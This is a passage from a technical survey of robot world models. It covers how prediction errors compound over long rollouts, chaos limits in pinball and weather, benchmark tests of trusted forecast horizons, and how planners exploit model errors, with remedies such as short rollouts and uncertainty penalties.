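Nobody can improve on that figure without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct an environment and a model that reach it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that further gains must come from what developers train the model to do.

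The simulation lemma works well at the table's edge, because a glass on the floor is just another state with some probability. But it doesn't account for how far off a prediction is. A model that always places the glass exactly 1 mm from its true position never predicts the right state, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound is nearly useless. The distance formula works well for that model. An overseer would probably want the distance formula for carrying and sliding, and the lemma for drops, deletions and other outcomes that either happen or don't.

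### Pinball and the value of better measurement

Even a perfect model can't forecast some systems for long, because nobody can measure their starting state exactly. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) works through the example of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm and is at least d = 5 cm from its neighbours.

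Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance x apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least x/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so their paths diverge at an angle of at least 2x/R. When the balls reach the next disk, a distance d = 5 cm away, they are at least 2dx/R apart. With these measurements, 2d/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5.

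If the gap starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹² (about 244 million) to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting up the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

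A *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures this growth as the average rate at which two almost identical states separate. A small initial error e_0 becomes about e_0 × exp(λn) after n steps. A positive exponent means that the system is sensitive to tiny differences, which is characteristic of chaos. In the pinball example, λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Because λ is an average over a long run, while the growth factor L is the most a single step can multiply an error, a robot's plan can include a few moves that magnify errors and still have a negative exponent overall.

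The number of steps before the error reaches some tolerable size D is roughly

n = ln(D/e_0)/λ

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of predictable steps, ln(10)/λ. In pinball this is about 1.4 bounces, so someone who can predict about two bounces by knowing the ball's position to within a millimetre could predict about six by knowing it to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Improving the model has a similar effect when L is above 1. At L = 1.2, cutting the model's one-step error to a tenth gives the robot only about 12 more moves before the bound reaches the same size.

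### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied physical case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week or so limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that such a limit might be absolute because smaller errors grow faster.

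Suppose, for illustration, that an error the size of a continent takes 8 days to ruin a forecast, an error half that size takes 4 days to grow that large, the next size down takes 2 days, and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never reaches 16 days, so the forecast fails before then however small the first error. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in measurement lets you predict the same number of extra bounces, but in Lorenz's atmosphere each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for the stronger claim that better measurement cannot extend a forecast past a fixed limit.

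In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested the effect with ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of physics. They started forecasts with weather services' current uncertainty about initial conditions, then reduced it in stages to a thousandth of that level. The forecast range grew steadily until the uncertainty had fallen to about a tenth of its current level. Further reductions helped less and less, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days by the chosen measure.

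Selz and Craig then repeated the experiment with models that learn from past weather. Like a robot's world model, these models make long forecasts by rollout, though they don't take actions as input. Several of them, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora, gained as much from each improvement as from the one before, as if forecasts could be extended forever. For some others the gains levelled off, but only because of numerical noise. In two cases the noise disappeared when they ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

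Newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them over a single five-day period. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. NeuralGCM-ENS failed most clearly, as its forecasts at scales of about 400 km started more than ten times too close together and never spread out as expected.

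In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that training data for weather models omits small, fast events, so the models never learn how quickly errors grow at those scales. They demonstrated this in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on coarse records of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

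The four official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days, although its errors grow much more like those of a physical model. Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast, because the model learns the average effect of small events and avoids the errors that those events amplify.

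This is a concern for anyone who estimates a model's reliable horizon by slightly changing the starting state and watching how quickly the rollouts separate. That test measures how fast errors grow in the model rather than in the real world. The rollouts of a robot's model trained on smoothed recordings might stay close together while the real glasses ended up in quite different places.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, another learned model, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset that they optimised over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, in which case the slow error growth in learned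 models might not be a defect.

The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from a suitable starting point. It is weaker evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for a month, because finding that starting point required knowing the outcome. The adjustments also seem to compensate partly for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question, and that seems the safer view for now.

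The two-week limit was perhaps never precise. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes one participant in the early work who saw no reason for a fixed number, since the limit should vary with the region, the weather regime and the scale of the pattern.

### Predicting the endpoint directly

If errors accumulate because a model takes its own predictions as input, an obvious remedy is to predict the final state in one step. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) reports that predicting the state at the target time directly gives much better forecasts than taking many small steps, and that these forecasts stay useful further ahead.

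Li and colleagues built a model of this kind for simulated bodies such as a walking humanoid. It takes the starting state and the whole sequence of actions, then predicts only where the body will end up. On recordings of mostly skilled movement, its squared error for the humanoid was 0.28 after one step and 5.8 after 100. The error of a comparison model that chained short predictions together rose from 0.39 to 49.5 over the same range.

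Most of the benefit seems to come from the training goal. When Li and colleagues retrained the competing model to predict up to 100 steps ahead, it nearly caught up at long horizons, although its one-step predictions became worse.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this replaces one difficulty with another. The recursion no longer applies, but the network now has to learn the combined effect of the whole sequence, which is harder. If the robot has 5 options at each of 20 moves, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences, and the training data can include only a tiny fraction of them. The error can also still grow with the horizon. For a simulated two-legged walker, it rose from 3.7 at 100 steps to 18.9 at 200 steps, twice the longest horizon in training.

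Direct prediction also doesn't reduce uncertainty in the starting state. If the real table turns a 1 mm difference into a 38 mm difference over 20 moves, a robot that misplaces the glass by 1 mm at the start can end up 38 mm out, even with a flawless endpoint model. In pinball, a model that predicted the 13th bounce directly would be limited by the same atomic uncertainty as one that worked through the bounces in order.

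A forecast of only the endpoint also doesn't show an overseer the route. For example, a glass can arrive safely in the rack after passing through the candle flame. Li and colleagues' model can predict intermediate states if someone gives it the first move, then the first two, and so on, but nothing forces these predictions to form a consistent path.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its model predicts a series of future states in one pass, which helps to train the policy. The policy also proposes a series of actions, but the robot carries out only the first before it takes a new observation.

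### Whether chaos limits what an agent can plan

Heninger argues from pinball that chaos sets an upper limit on what any intelligence can achieve, because an agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He also describes how professional players get around this by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoiding the parts of the board where the ball's path is chaotic.

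Critics rightly argue that this point undermines the broader conclusion. The calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches, but a skilled player intervenes with each shot and needs to predict only the next one. Similarly, a robot that can choose how to clear a table could avoid stacking the bowls, keep glasses well away from the edge, and slide plates into a slotted rack that corrects small errors. An agent that always chooses safe methods doesn't need an accurate model of what would happen if it used dangerous ones.

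Another reply is that agents can correct as they go. Few people could predict where a broom balanced on their palm would be in ten seconds if they kept their hand still, but many can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Engineers confine the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors similarly, using fast controllers that act before small disturbances become large. Sensitivity can even help, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect. But the agent must observe the system often enough and act quickly enough. Correction doesn't help a robot that carries out 20 moves without looking, or one that has already let go of the glass.

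Heninger's ceiling therefore matters much more for approving a plan than for carrying it out. An owner who watches the predicted video, approves all 20 moves and leaves relies on a long forecast. If the robot checks the table after every move, success depends mainly on short forecasts and on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes. The owner may still be unable to predict exactly where each glass will end up, but often will not need to.

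Critics also point out that totals and averages can be predictable when individual events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. Similarly, a café that uses clearing robots might forecast its monthly breakages fairly accurately and decide that the cost is acceptable. These forecasts fail if conditions change, for example if the café buys taller glasses. They are also of little use to an owner with a single irreplaceable glass on the table, who would do better to move it before the robot starts.

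## Measuring how far ahead a model can be trusted

An overseer who can't calculate a useful error bound can instead test the model against recordings of what happened. This provides no guarantee, but it shows how many moves or seconds ahead the forecasts were accurate enough to use.

### Replaying real recordings

The test has five steps.

1. Record the robot doing its real tasks, saving both the camera images and the exact commands. Keep the recordings in which it misses, spills or drops something.
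2. Give the model the first image of each recording and the same commands, but none of the later images.
3. Compare the prediction with the recording after 5 moves, 10 moves, 15 moves and so on.
4. Work out the results for each task separately, and report the worst task as well as the average.
5. Decide how much error the task can tolerate. The *trusted horizon* is the longest horizon at which the error stays within that limit.

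Suppose a company tests the model behind its clearing robot and counts how often the model predicts the wrong outcome, such as a glass standing in the rack when it really fell over. The results might be:

| Task | 5 moves | 10 moves | 15 moves | 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Cutlery | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Glasses | 1% | 4% | 11% | 24% |
| Average | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

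If the owner can accept a wrong forecast 5% of the time, the average error rate suggests a trusted horizon of 15 moves. But at 15 moves the model is wrong about glasses 11% of the time, so the horizon for a table with glasses on it should be 10 moves.

Recordings of failures matter because a model that always predicts success would get a perfect score on recordings of successes. The number of recordings matters too, because a model that makes no mistakes in 100 recordings could still have a true error rate of about 3%, which may be too high if a mistake would cause a fire.

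A horizon measured this way applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) contrasts such empirical horizons with certified ones, which have a proven error limit. Classical engineering models could be certified for tens of seconds. Learned models can run for much longer, but without a proven error limit, their long horizons are not yet much use where failure would be very harmful.

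Planning right up to the limit is also unwise. *Certified World Models* (2026) reports a certified horizon of 82 steps for one model in a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, but planning worked best at 41 steps and failed completely at 164 or more.

### WorldOracle

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind so far, released in October by a group that includes researchers from Nvidia and the robot maker AgiBot. It compares seven world models with real recordings of four tasks: picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening and closing drawers.

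For the main test, human operators controlled a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2, in 100 recordings of about two minutes each. Each recording contains several consecutive attempts, about 40% of which failed. In the recordings that Duan and colleagues used to adapt the models to this robot, only about 20% of attempts failed, so a model that had learned to predict success would do badly on the test. They also recorded a second robot, called YAM, and human hands. In another 60 recordings, a trained policy controlled the G2, and the robot's movements include more hesitation and jitter.

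Each model received the first image and the full list of commands, then generated the rest of the video without seeing the real scene again. Duan and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 100 on four measures:

- *Physical state correctness* is whether each attempt ends with the right result. A language model checks the predicted image against statements about the real one, for example that the blue towel is on the table.
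- *Interaction spatial alignment* is how close the arms and objects stay to their real positions throughout.
- *Key interaction area fidelity* is how closely the arms and objects resemble the real ones, ignoring the background.
- *Multi-view action coherence* is whether the arms are in the right place from three cameras at once.

The overall score in the table below averages only the first three measures because most of the models generate only one camera view. The G2 test included five of the seven models.

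| Model | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full episode | Correct outcomes, first 30 s | Correct outcomes, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |

Cosmos 3 ranks second over the first 30 seconds but last over the full episode, while IRASim moves from last to second. Someone who tested these models only on short clips could easily pick the wrong one for a long task.

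The full-episode scores also make the later predictions look better than they are, because they include the first 30 seconds. Assuming every second counts equally, Cosmos 3 averaged only about 17 after the first 30 seconds, and GE-Sim about 60. An overseer deciding how far ahead to trust a model should therefore score each stretch of time separately.

None of the five models was accurate enough for an owner who wanted nine in ten outcomes to be right, even over 30 seconds. The best, GE-Sim, got about 73% of the checks right. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because the checks in the fruit task can include fruit that the robot never touched, and a model can get those right by leaving the fruit where it was.

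The scores seem to match human judgment. When Duan and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of predictions beside the real recording, the participants' choices agreed with the scores in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

### Right about the arm, wrong about the fruit

In one *WorldOracle* example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model's video shows the gripper picking it up. Duan and colleagues call this a hallucinated grasp. This error is particularly dangerous for an overseer because the video appears to show a successful grasp.

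Scoring the arm and the object separately shows how such errors can occur. Over the first 30 seconds on the G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm position and 45.4 for the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model that Duan and colleagues tested scored lower for the objects, on both robots and with human hands.

This is probably because the commands nearly determine the arm's position. If a command moves the gripper 10 cm to the left, the model only has to draw it there. The commands don't specify where the fruit will go, so the model has to infer that from the fruit's shape, the friction, and exactly where the fingers touch it. A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether the fruit rises or stays on the table. If most training videos show fruit rising when a gripper closes, the model's best prediction when the picture is unclear is also that the fruit will rise.

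Errors in position and outcome can occur independently. In one example, a model scored 80.8 for position but zero for outcome because it predicted that a drawer would stay open when the robot had closed it. In another, a model correctly predicted that the gripper would be holding the yellow towel, but scored only 9.7 for position because the predicted arm and towel followed the wrong path.

Picking up fruit was the hardest task for GE-Sim and the other models. Duan and colleagues suggest that small objects need more precise contact, whereas a drawer is large and can only slide in and out. Glasses and medicine bottles are probably more like the fruit than the drawer, so a good average over all four tasks would be weak evidence that a model's predictions about them can be trusted.

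### Limits on comparing the models

GE-Sim's lead does not show that its design is better. It receives the commands as maps drawn onto the camera image, which may help it place the arm. But Duan and colleagues caution that the models also differ in earlier training, architecture and memory, so the test can't isolate the cause. GE-Sim had trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the test robot. On YAM, its lead over the next best model shrank from about 20 points to about 7.

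The models also differ in how often they reuse their own predictions. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) argues that errors accumulate with each run of a model, so the horizon should be measured in runs as well as steps. GE-Sim generates 25 frames per run and Ctrl-World generates 5, so producing 600 frames takes 24 runs of GE-Sim and 120 of Ctrl-World. *WorldArena 2.0* adds that a limit in the software's settings is not a measured horizon, since a program that allows 500-step rollouts may produce useless ones.

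Scores for the two robots, G2 and YAM, and the human hands are not comparable, because the models had training data made for the G2 test, public data from quite different scenes for YAM, and none for the hands. A low score on YAM therefore does not mean that YAM is harder to predict.

### Different designs decay differently

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, give good reasons not to extrapolate from a model's error over a few steps. They compared four designs in simulated environments, including rolling cylinders, spinning tops and Atari games, where they knew the exact state. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90 on its own.

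One of the designs, MoSim, learns equations for how the state changes from moment to moment. Over the 90 steps it was the most accurate on the spinning top. Its squared error was 0.63, compared with 342 for the least accurate model, a recurrent network. On the Atari game Pong it was the worst of the four, probably because the game's state changes too abruptly for such equations.

MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially as the rollouts lengthened. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model using only the latest state, which gives it little chance to correct its errors. Errors grew less in a recurrent network, a transformer and a diffusion model. Li and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the particular run and rely instead on what they have learned about the environment in general.

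An error curve can be flat because the predictions are already useless and have little room to get worse. Errors on the spinning top even fell towards the end, apparently because the top had stopped moving. Similarly, a robot's model might correctly predict that the table will be empty at the end of the evening after getting most of the moves in between wrong.

An overseer who cares about a robot's position should measure a model's error in centimetres, because error in the model's internal numbers can hide the point at which its predictions fail. *BeJEPA* (2026) replayed commands from a real humanoid robot in a latent world model. The error in the model's internal numbers grew at a steady rate, with no obvious cutoff for trusting the predictions. But the robot's predicted position and heading stayed close to the truth for about eight steps, or 160 milliseconds, before their errors grew more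 quickly.

Training on predictions several steps long can improve the curve, as with the simulated humanoid. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for controlling small drones this way.

### When the less accurate model plans better

How far ahead a forecast can be trusted also differs from the distance over which an agent can plan well. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026), a small reproduction study, shows how large the difference can be. It tested LeWorldModel, a compact latent world model, on a simulated task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door.

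Singh compared the original developers' trained version with two of Singh's own, an early one trained with data-handling mistakes and a corrected one. The one-step errors in the table are relative to assuming that nothing moves, so an error of 1 would mean the model predicted no better than that assumption. Each version attempted the same 50 episodes, with goals taken from 25 or 100 steps later in a recording.

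| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For nearby goals, versions with lower one-step error succeeded more often, although with 50 episodes Singh could not rule out that the corrected version's lead was due to chance. For distant goals, the early version, which had the largest one-step error, was clearly the best. With 50 steps allowed, it finished on average 41 units from the goal. The two more accurate versions travelled too far and finished 117 and 123 units away, farther than an agent moving at random (111 units).

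Singh suggests that an accurate model makes the differences between plans look sharper, so the planner commits to the largest possible movements, while a vaguer model leads to more moderate ones. The planner scores only where each plan ends, so nothing discourages it from moving too fast along the way. Singh did not test this explanation. The early version also looked at one past frame while the other two looked at three, which could explain the difference instead.

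The finding also covers only one simple task and one planning method, with a single training run for each of Singh's two versions. The distant goals were unusual because almost all of them came from recordings in which the original agent ran out of time before reaching its target. The result shows that a low one-step error is not enough to choose a model for long tasks, but it doesn't show that inaccurate models generally plan better.

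A larger study, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), suggests that rollout length was part of the problem. It used a planner that looked five steps ahead to control a simulated robot arm. The study defined the model's *plannable range* as the greatest distance to a target at which the model still ranked an expert's next moves above at least 90% of random ones. The range was 5 to 10 steps, while the tasks took 16 to 53. A model 81 times larger had the same range.

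Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% when the target was 5 steps away to 41% when it was 20 steps away. A planner that looks five steps ahead picks the actions that bring it closest to the target within those steps, but sometimes it needs to go around an obstacle first. In Singh's test each plan covered 25 steps, so many of the distant goals were probably also too far away to reach within one plan. That alone would not explain why the accurate versions did worse than random movement.

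Whether a plan succeeds or fails is therefore weak evidence of how well the model predicted. Changing the planner may fix a failure. When Alrasheed and colleagues extended the rollout to a distant goal, success rose from 30% to 47%. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

### Splitting a long task into short ones

A household robot will rarely have an expert to supply subgoals, so researchers have built models that generate their own. One example is ID-WM, described in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which contains two world models. The upper one generates states that the agent could reach within about 25 steps, without specifying the actions, and a planner links five of these states into a sequence leading to the goal. The lower one predicts the results of individual actions, and the planner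 uses it to choose actions that reach each subgoal. For a robot clearing dishes, the subgoals might be plates on the counter, then glasses in the rack.

Zhou and colleagues tested ID-WM, a hierarchical model, on a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position using only camera images. They compared it with DINO-WM, a single-level model that ID-WM also uses as its lower level, so the difference between the two should reflect the hierarchy.

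| Distance to goal | DINO-WM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 26% |

This is a large improvement in how far the agent can plan, but it isn't evidence that anyone can trust a 75-step forecast. ID-WM observes the real state after trying to reach each subgoal and makes a new plan after each full set of subgoals, up to 15 times. Much of the benefit probably comes from replacing one long prediction with several short ones, each starting from a fresh observation. If an owner approved the first set of subgoals and left, the robot might later abandon that plan.

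Half of the 75-step attempts still failed. The agent could also correct a mistake by pushing the block back, whereas a mistake such as breaking a glass can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues tested only simulated navigation and pushing, and they note that the search makes ID-WM slower than simpler methods. For now, hierarchy looks most useful for long tasks with reversible stages and a real observation between each stage and the next.

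### What disagreement between models can reveal

Replaying recordings tells an overseer how a model did in the past. It would also help to know, before the robot moves, whether the forecast on the screen is one of the bad ones. The usual method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and see whether they agree. For M models f₁ to f_M, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the average prediction μ and the disagreement u as

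μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose three models predict that a glass will stop 100, 110 and 120 mm from the table's edge. The average is 110 mm, and the disagreement, measured as variance, is about 67 mm², or a typical spread of about 8 mm. The models usually differ only in their random starting values and in the order or selection of their training data. Their predictions tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that a situation is unlike the training data, and the robot can respond by planning fewer moves ahead.

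Comparing the predictions of several models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If five models all left out whether a cup was full, they would give every tipped cup about the same chance of a spill, so their predictions would be wrong even though they agreed almost perfectly.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three versions of DINO-WM's predictor on the block-pushing task and compared the disagreement among their predictions with the real error in the block's position. For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to error, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect). Over a long rollout, which is what a planner or an overseer relies on, the correlation fell almost to zero.

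When the simulated floor became slippery partway through, the position error nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to evidence the models did not use. All three models used the block's position in recent images, but not how it had responded to being pushed, which would reveal a slippery floor. Training more models of the same kind would not help, because they would not use that evidence either. The test covered one simulated task, and the three models had much less training than the original, although Khan and Šiljak found the same problem in the original model.

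The spread of an ensemble's predictions matches their actual error somewhat better when the models are more independent. Some ensembles save computing time by sharing most of one network and varying only the final part, so their errors are linked. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that replacing such an ensemble with five separately trained models roughly halved the mismatch between spread and error for predictions 100 steps ahead. The spread still did not give a reliable range for the true state.

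A low disagreement score therefore should not extend the trusted horizon, though a high one is a good reason to shorten it. Khan and Šiljak had more success with a simpler signal, the gap between the model's last prediction and what the camera then recorded. This gap doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold when something shoved the block unexpectedly. The signal arrives one move late, so the robot can't use it to save the first glass that slides on a wet table, but it can use it to recognise that a horizon measured on dry tables no longer applies.

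## Choosing a plan with an imperfect model

A horizon measured on recordings shows how well a model predicts typical plans, but a planner compares hundreds or thousands of plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. A plan can come top because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the winner's score is usually too high. Selecting plans that score well because the model is wrong about them is called *model exploitation*. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller excelled in a predicted game where the monsters never fired.

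### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose every plan the clearing robot considers would really earn 70 points out of 100. The model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 5 points. A plan picked at random is therefore scored correctly on average, but the plan with the highest score is the one with the most favourable error.

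| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner | Winner's predicted score | Winner's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 78 | 70 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 83 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 86 | 70 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. For a large number of plans, N, the overrating is roughly σ√(2 ln N). *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) applies this approximation to world models. Comparing more plans therefore requires a more accurate model. To keep the overrating from growing when it compares 1,000 plans instead of 10, the robot would need a model with less than half the error.

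Real plans differ in quality, so searching does help. If the plans' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the plan with the highest forecast out of 100 looks about 18 points better than average and is really about 9 points better. An owner who knew σ could discount the forecast.

The danger is greater when the model's errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, because more search can then make the result worse. Suppose familiar grasps are worth 70 points and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 2, while unfamiliar grasps are worth only 55 and the standard deviation is 10. If the planner compares five of each, the best familiar grasp scores about 72 on average and the best unfamiliar one about 67, so the planner usually makes the right choice. If it compares 500 of each, the averages are about 76 and 85, and the planner almost always picks a grasp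 worth 55.

For example, the clearing robot's training recordings might show it lifting one glass at a time. Its planner also evaluates a plan to pinch two glasses together by their rims while the arm is still moving. In the recordings, many glasses rise after the gripper closes, so the model predicts that both will rise. This plan saves several moves and gets the top score. The owner sees a quick, tidy video of the predicted result, but in the kitchen both glasses slip.

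### What happens when planners search harder

Jia and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulated door-opening task. Their planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome looked most like a picture of the goal. The model predicted that the chosen actions would open the door and scored them above a known solution, but the door stayed half open.

Jia and colleagues studied why planners fail by using the planner's own model to score a known solution to each failed task. If the solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, they classed the failure as a *search failure*, because the planner had missed a solution that its model would have ranked first. Otherwise they classed it as a *scoring failure*. With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures at pushing a T-shaped block were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures were scoring failures.

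Quadrupling the search raised block-pushing successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second model, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, though that could be chance.

The scoring rule was sound on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the real outcomes of plans for the same task, it ranked a success above a failure 98% of the time. When they applied it to the predicted outcomes, it did so only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance.

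More search can also help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) raised the number of action sequences compared when planning to push a block from 320 to 9,000. Success rose from 12.5% to 67.4% with the same model and scoring rule. But after the larger search, the top-scored plan succeeded no more often than one drawn at random from the final round, at 66.7% for both. The score had helped the search find good plans but was no help in choosing among those in the final round.

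Some learned models are too inaccurate to plan with. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) describes a planner that solved every episode of a simulated pushing task when it used the simulator as its model. With either of two learned models it solved none, while random actions solved 15%. One learned model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm when nothing had touched them. Retraining the other on more varied data, including the approach angles that the planner tried, raised the planner's success rate with it to 23%, which was not significantly better than random.

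### Hallucinated value

Exploitation can also affect a policy that learns from predicted experience. *Dyna*, a common approach that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, keeps an estimate of each state's *value*, the total future reward the agent can expect from there. After each real or predicted move, a Bellman update passes some of the new state's value back to the old one.

If the model predicts a state that can't occur, the agent never visits it, so experience never corrects its value. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call such values *hallucinated*. They illustrate the problem with BorderWorld, a simple map with a goal and a border that the agent can't enter. A network learns that moving west reduces the agent's first coordinate by one, and wrongly predicts the same change at the border.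 If unvisited states start with high values, the impossible position looks attractive, and the agent may learn to push against the border instead of going to the goal.

The clearing robot could similarly learn to seek a state in which it holds two glasses by their rims. Possible but rare states cause the same problem, because their values are estimated from little experience.

Aminmansour and colleagues' solution is to run the model backwards. The model starts from a state the agent has visited and predicts what might have come before it, so each update uses the value of a real state. This was more robust in BorderWorld and in three standard test environments. One drawback is that a backward model depends on the agent's past behaviour. If the robot changes its route to the rack, the likely states before "glass in rack" change too, even though the physics stays the same.

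### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each rollout from a state recorded in the environment and predicts only a few steps. The policy trains on many of these short rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

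In a simulated hopping task, the best results came from gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues found little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors when rollouts were short. The policy's predicted and real rewards were highly correlated, and the model tended to underestimate real rewards across the test environments.

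The drawback of a short rollout is that it doesn't show delayed harm. If the robot leaves a glass near the edge on move 3 and its elbow knocks the glass off on move 15, a five-step rollout from the start shows no problem. MBPO also keeps collecting real experience as the policy changes, which is easy in a simulator but could break many glasses in a kitchen.

Another remedy is to subtract points where the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed this for agents that learn only from existing recordings. They replace the reward r with

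r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ scales the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the policy's total penalised reward in the model can't exceed its real total reward.

In the grasp example, the best unfamiliar grasp had a predicted score of 85 and the best familiar one 76. Suppose u is 30 points for the unfamiliar grasp and 6 for the familiar one, with λ = 1. The scores fall to 55 and 70, so the robot picks the familiar grasp. But if u is only 10 for the unfamiliar grasp, its score is 75 and the robot picks it instead.

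The guarantee therefore depends on u never underestimating the error, but MOPO's working version only approximates u from its models' predicted uncertainty. This is a serious weakness because the models can make similar predictions that are all wrong, as with Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. If u is too high, the robot rejects good plans. The approach is still useful, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to train policies for real robots.

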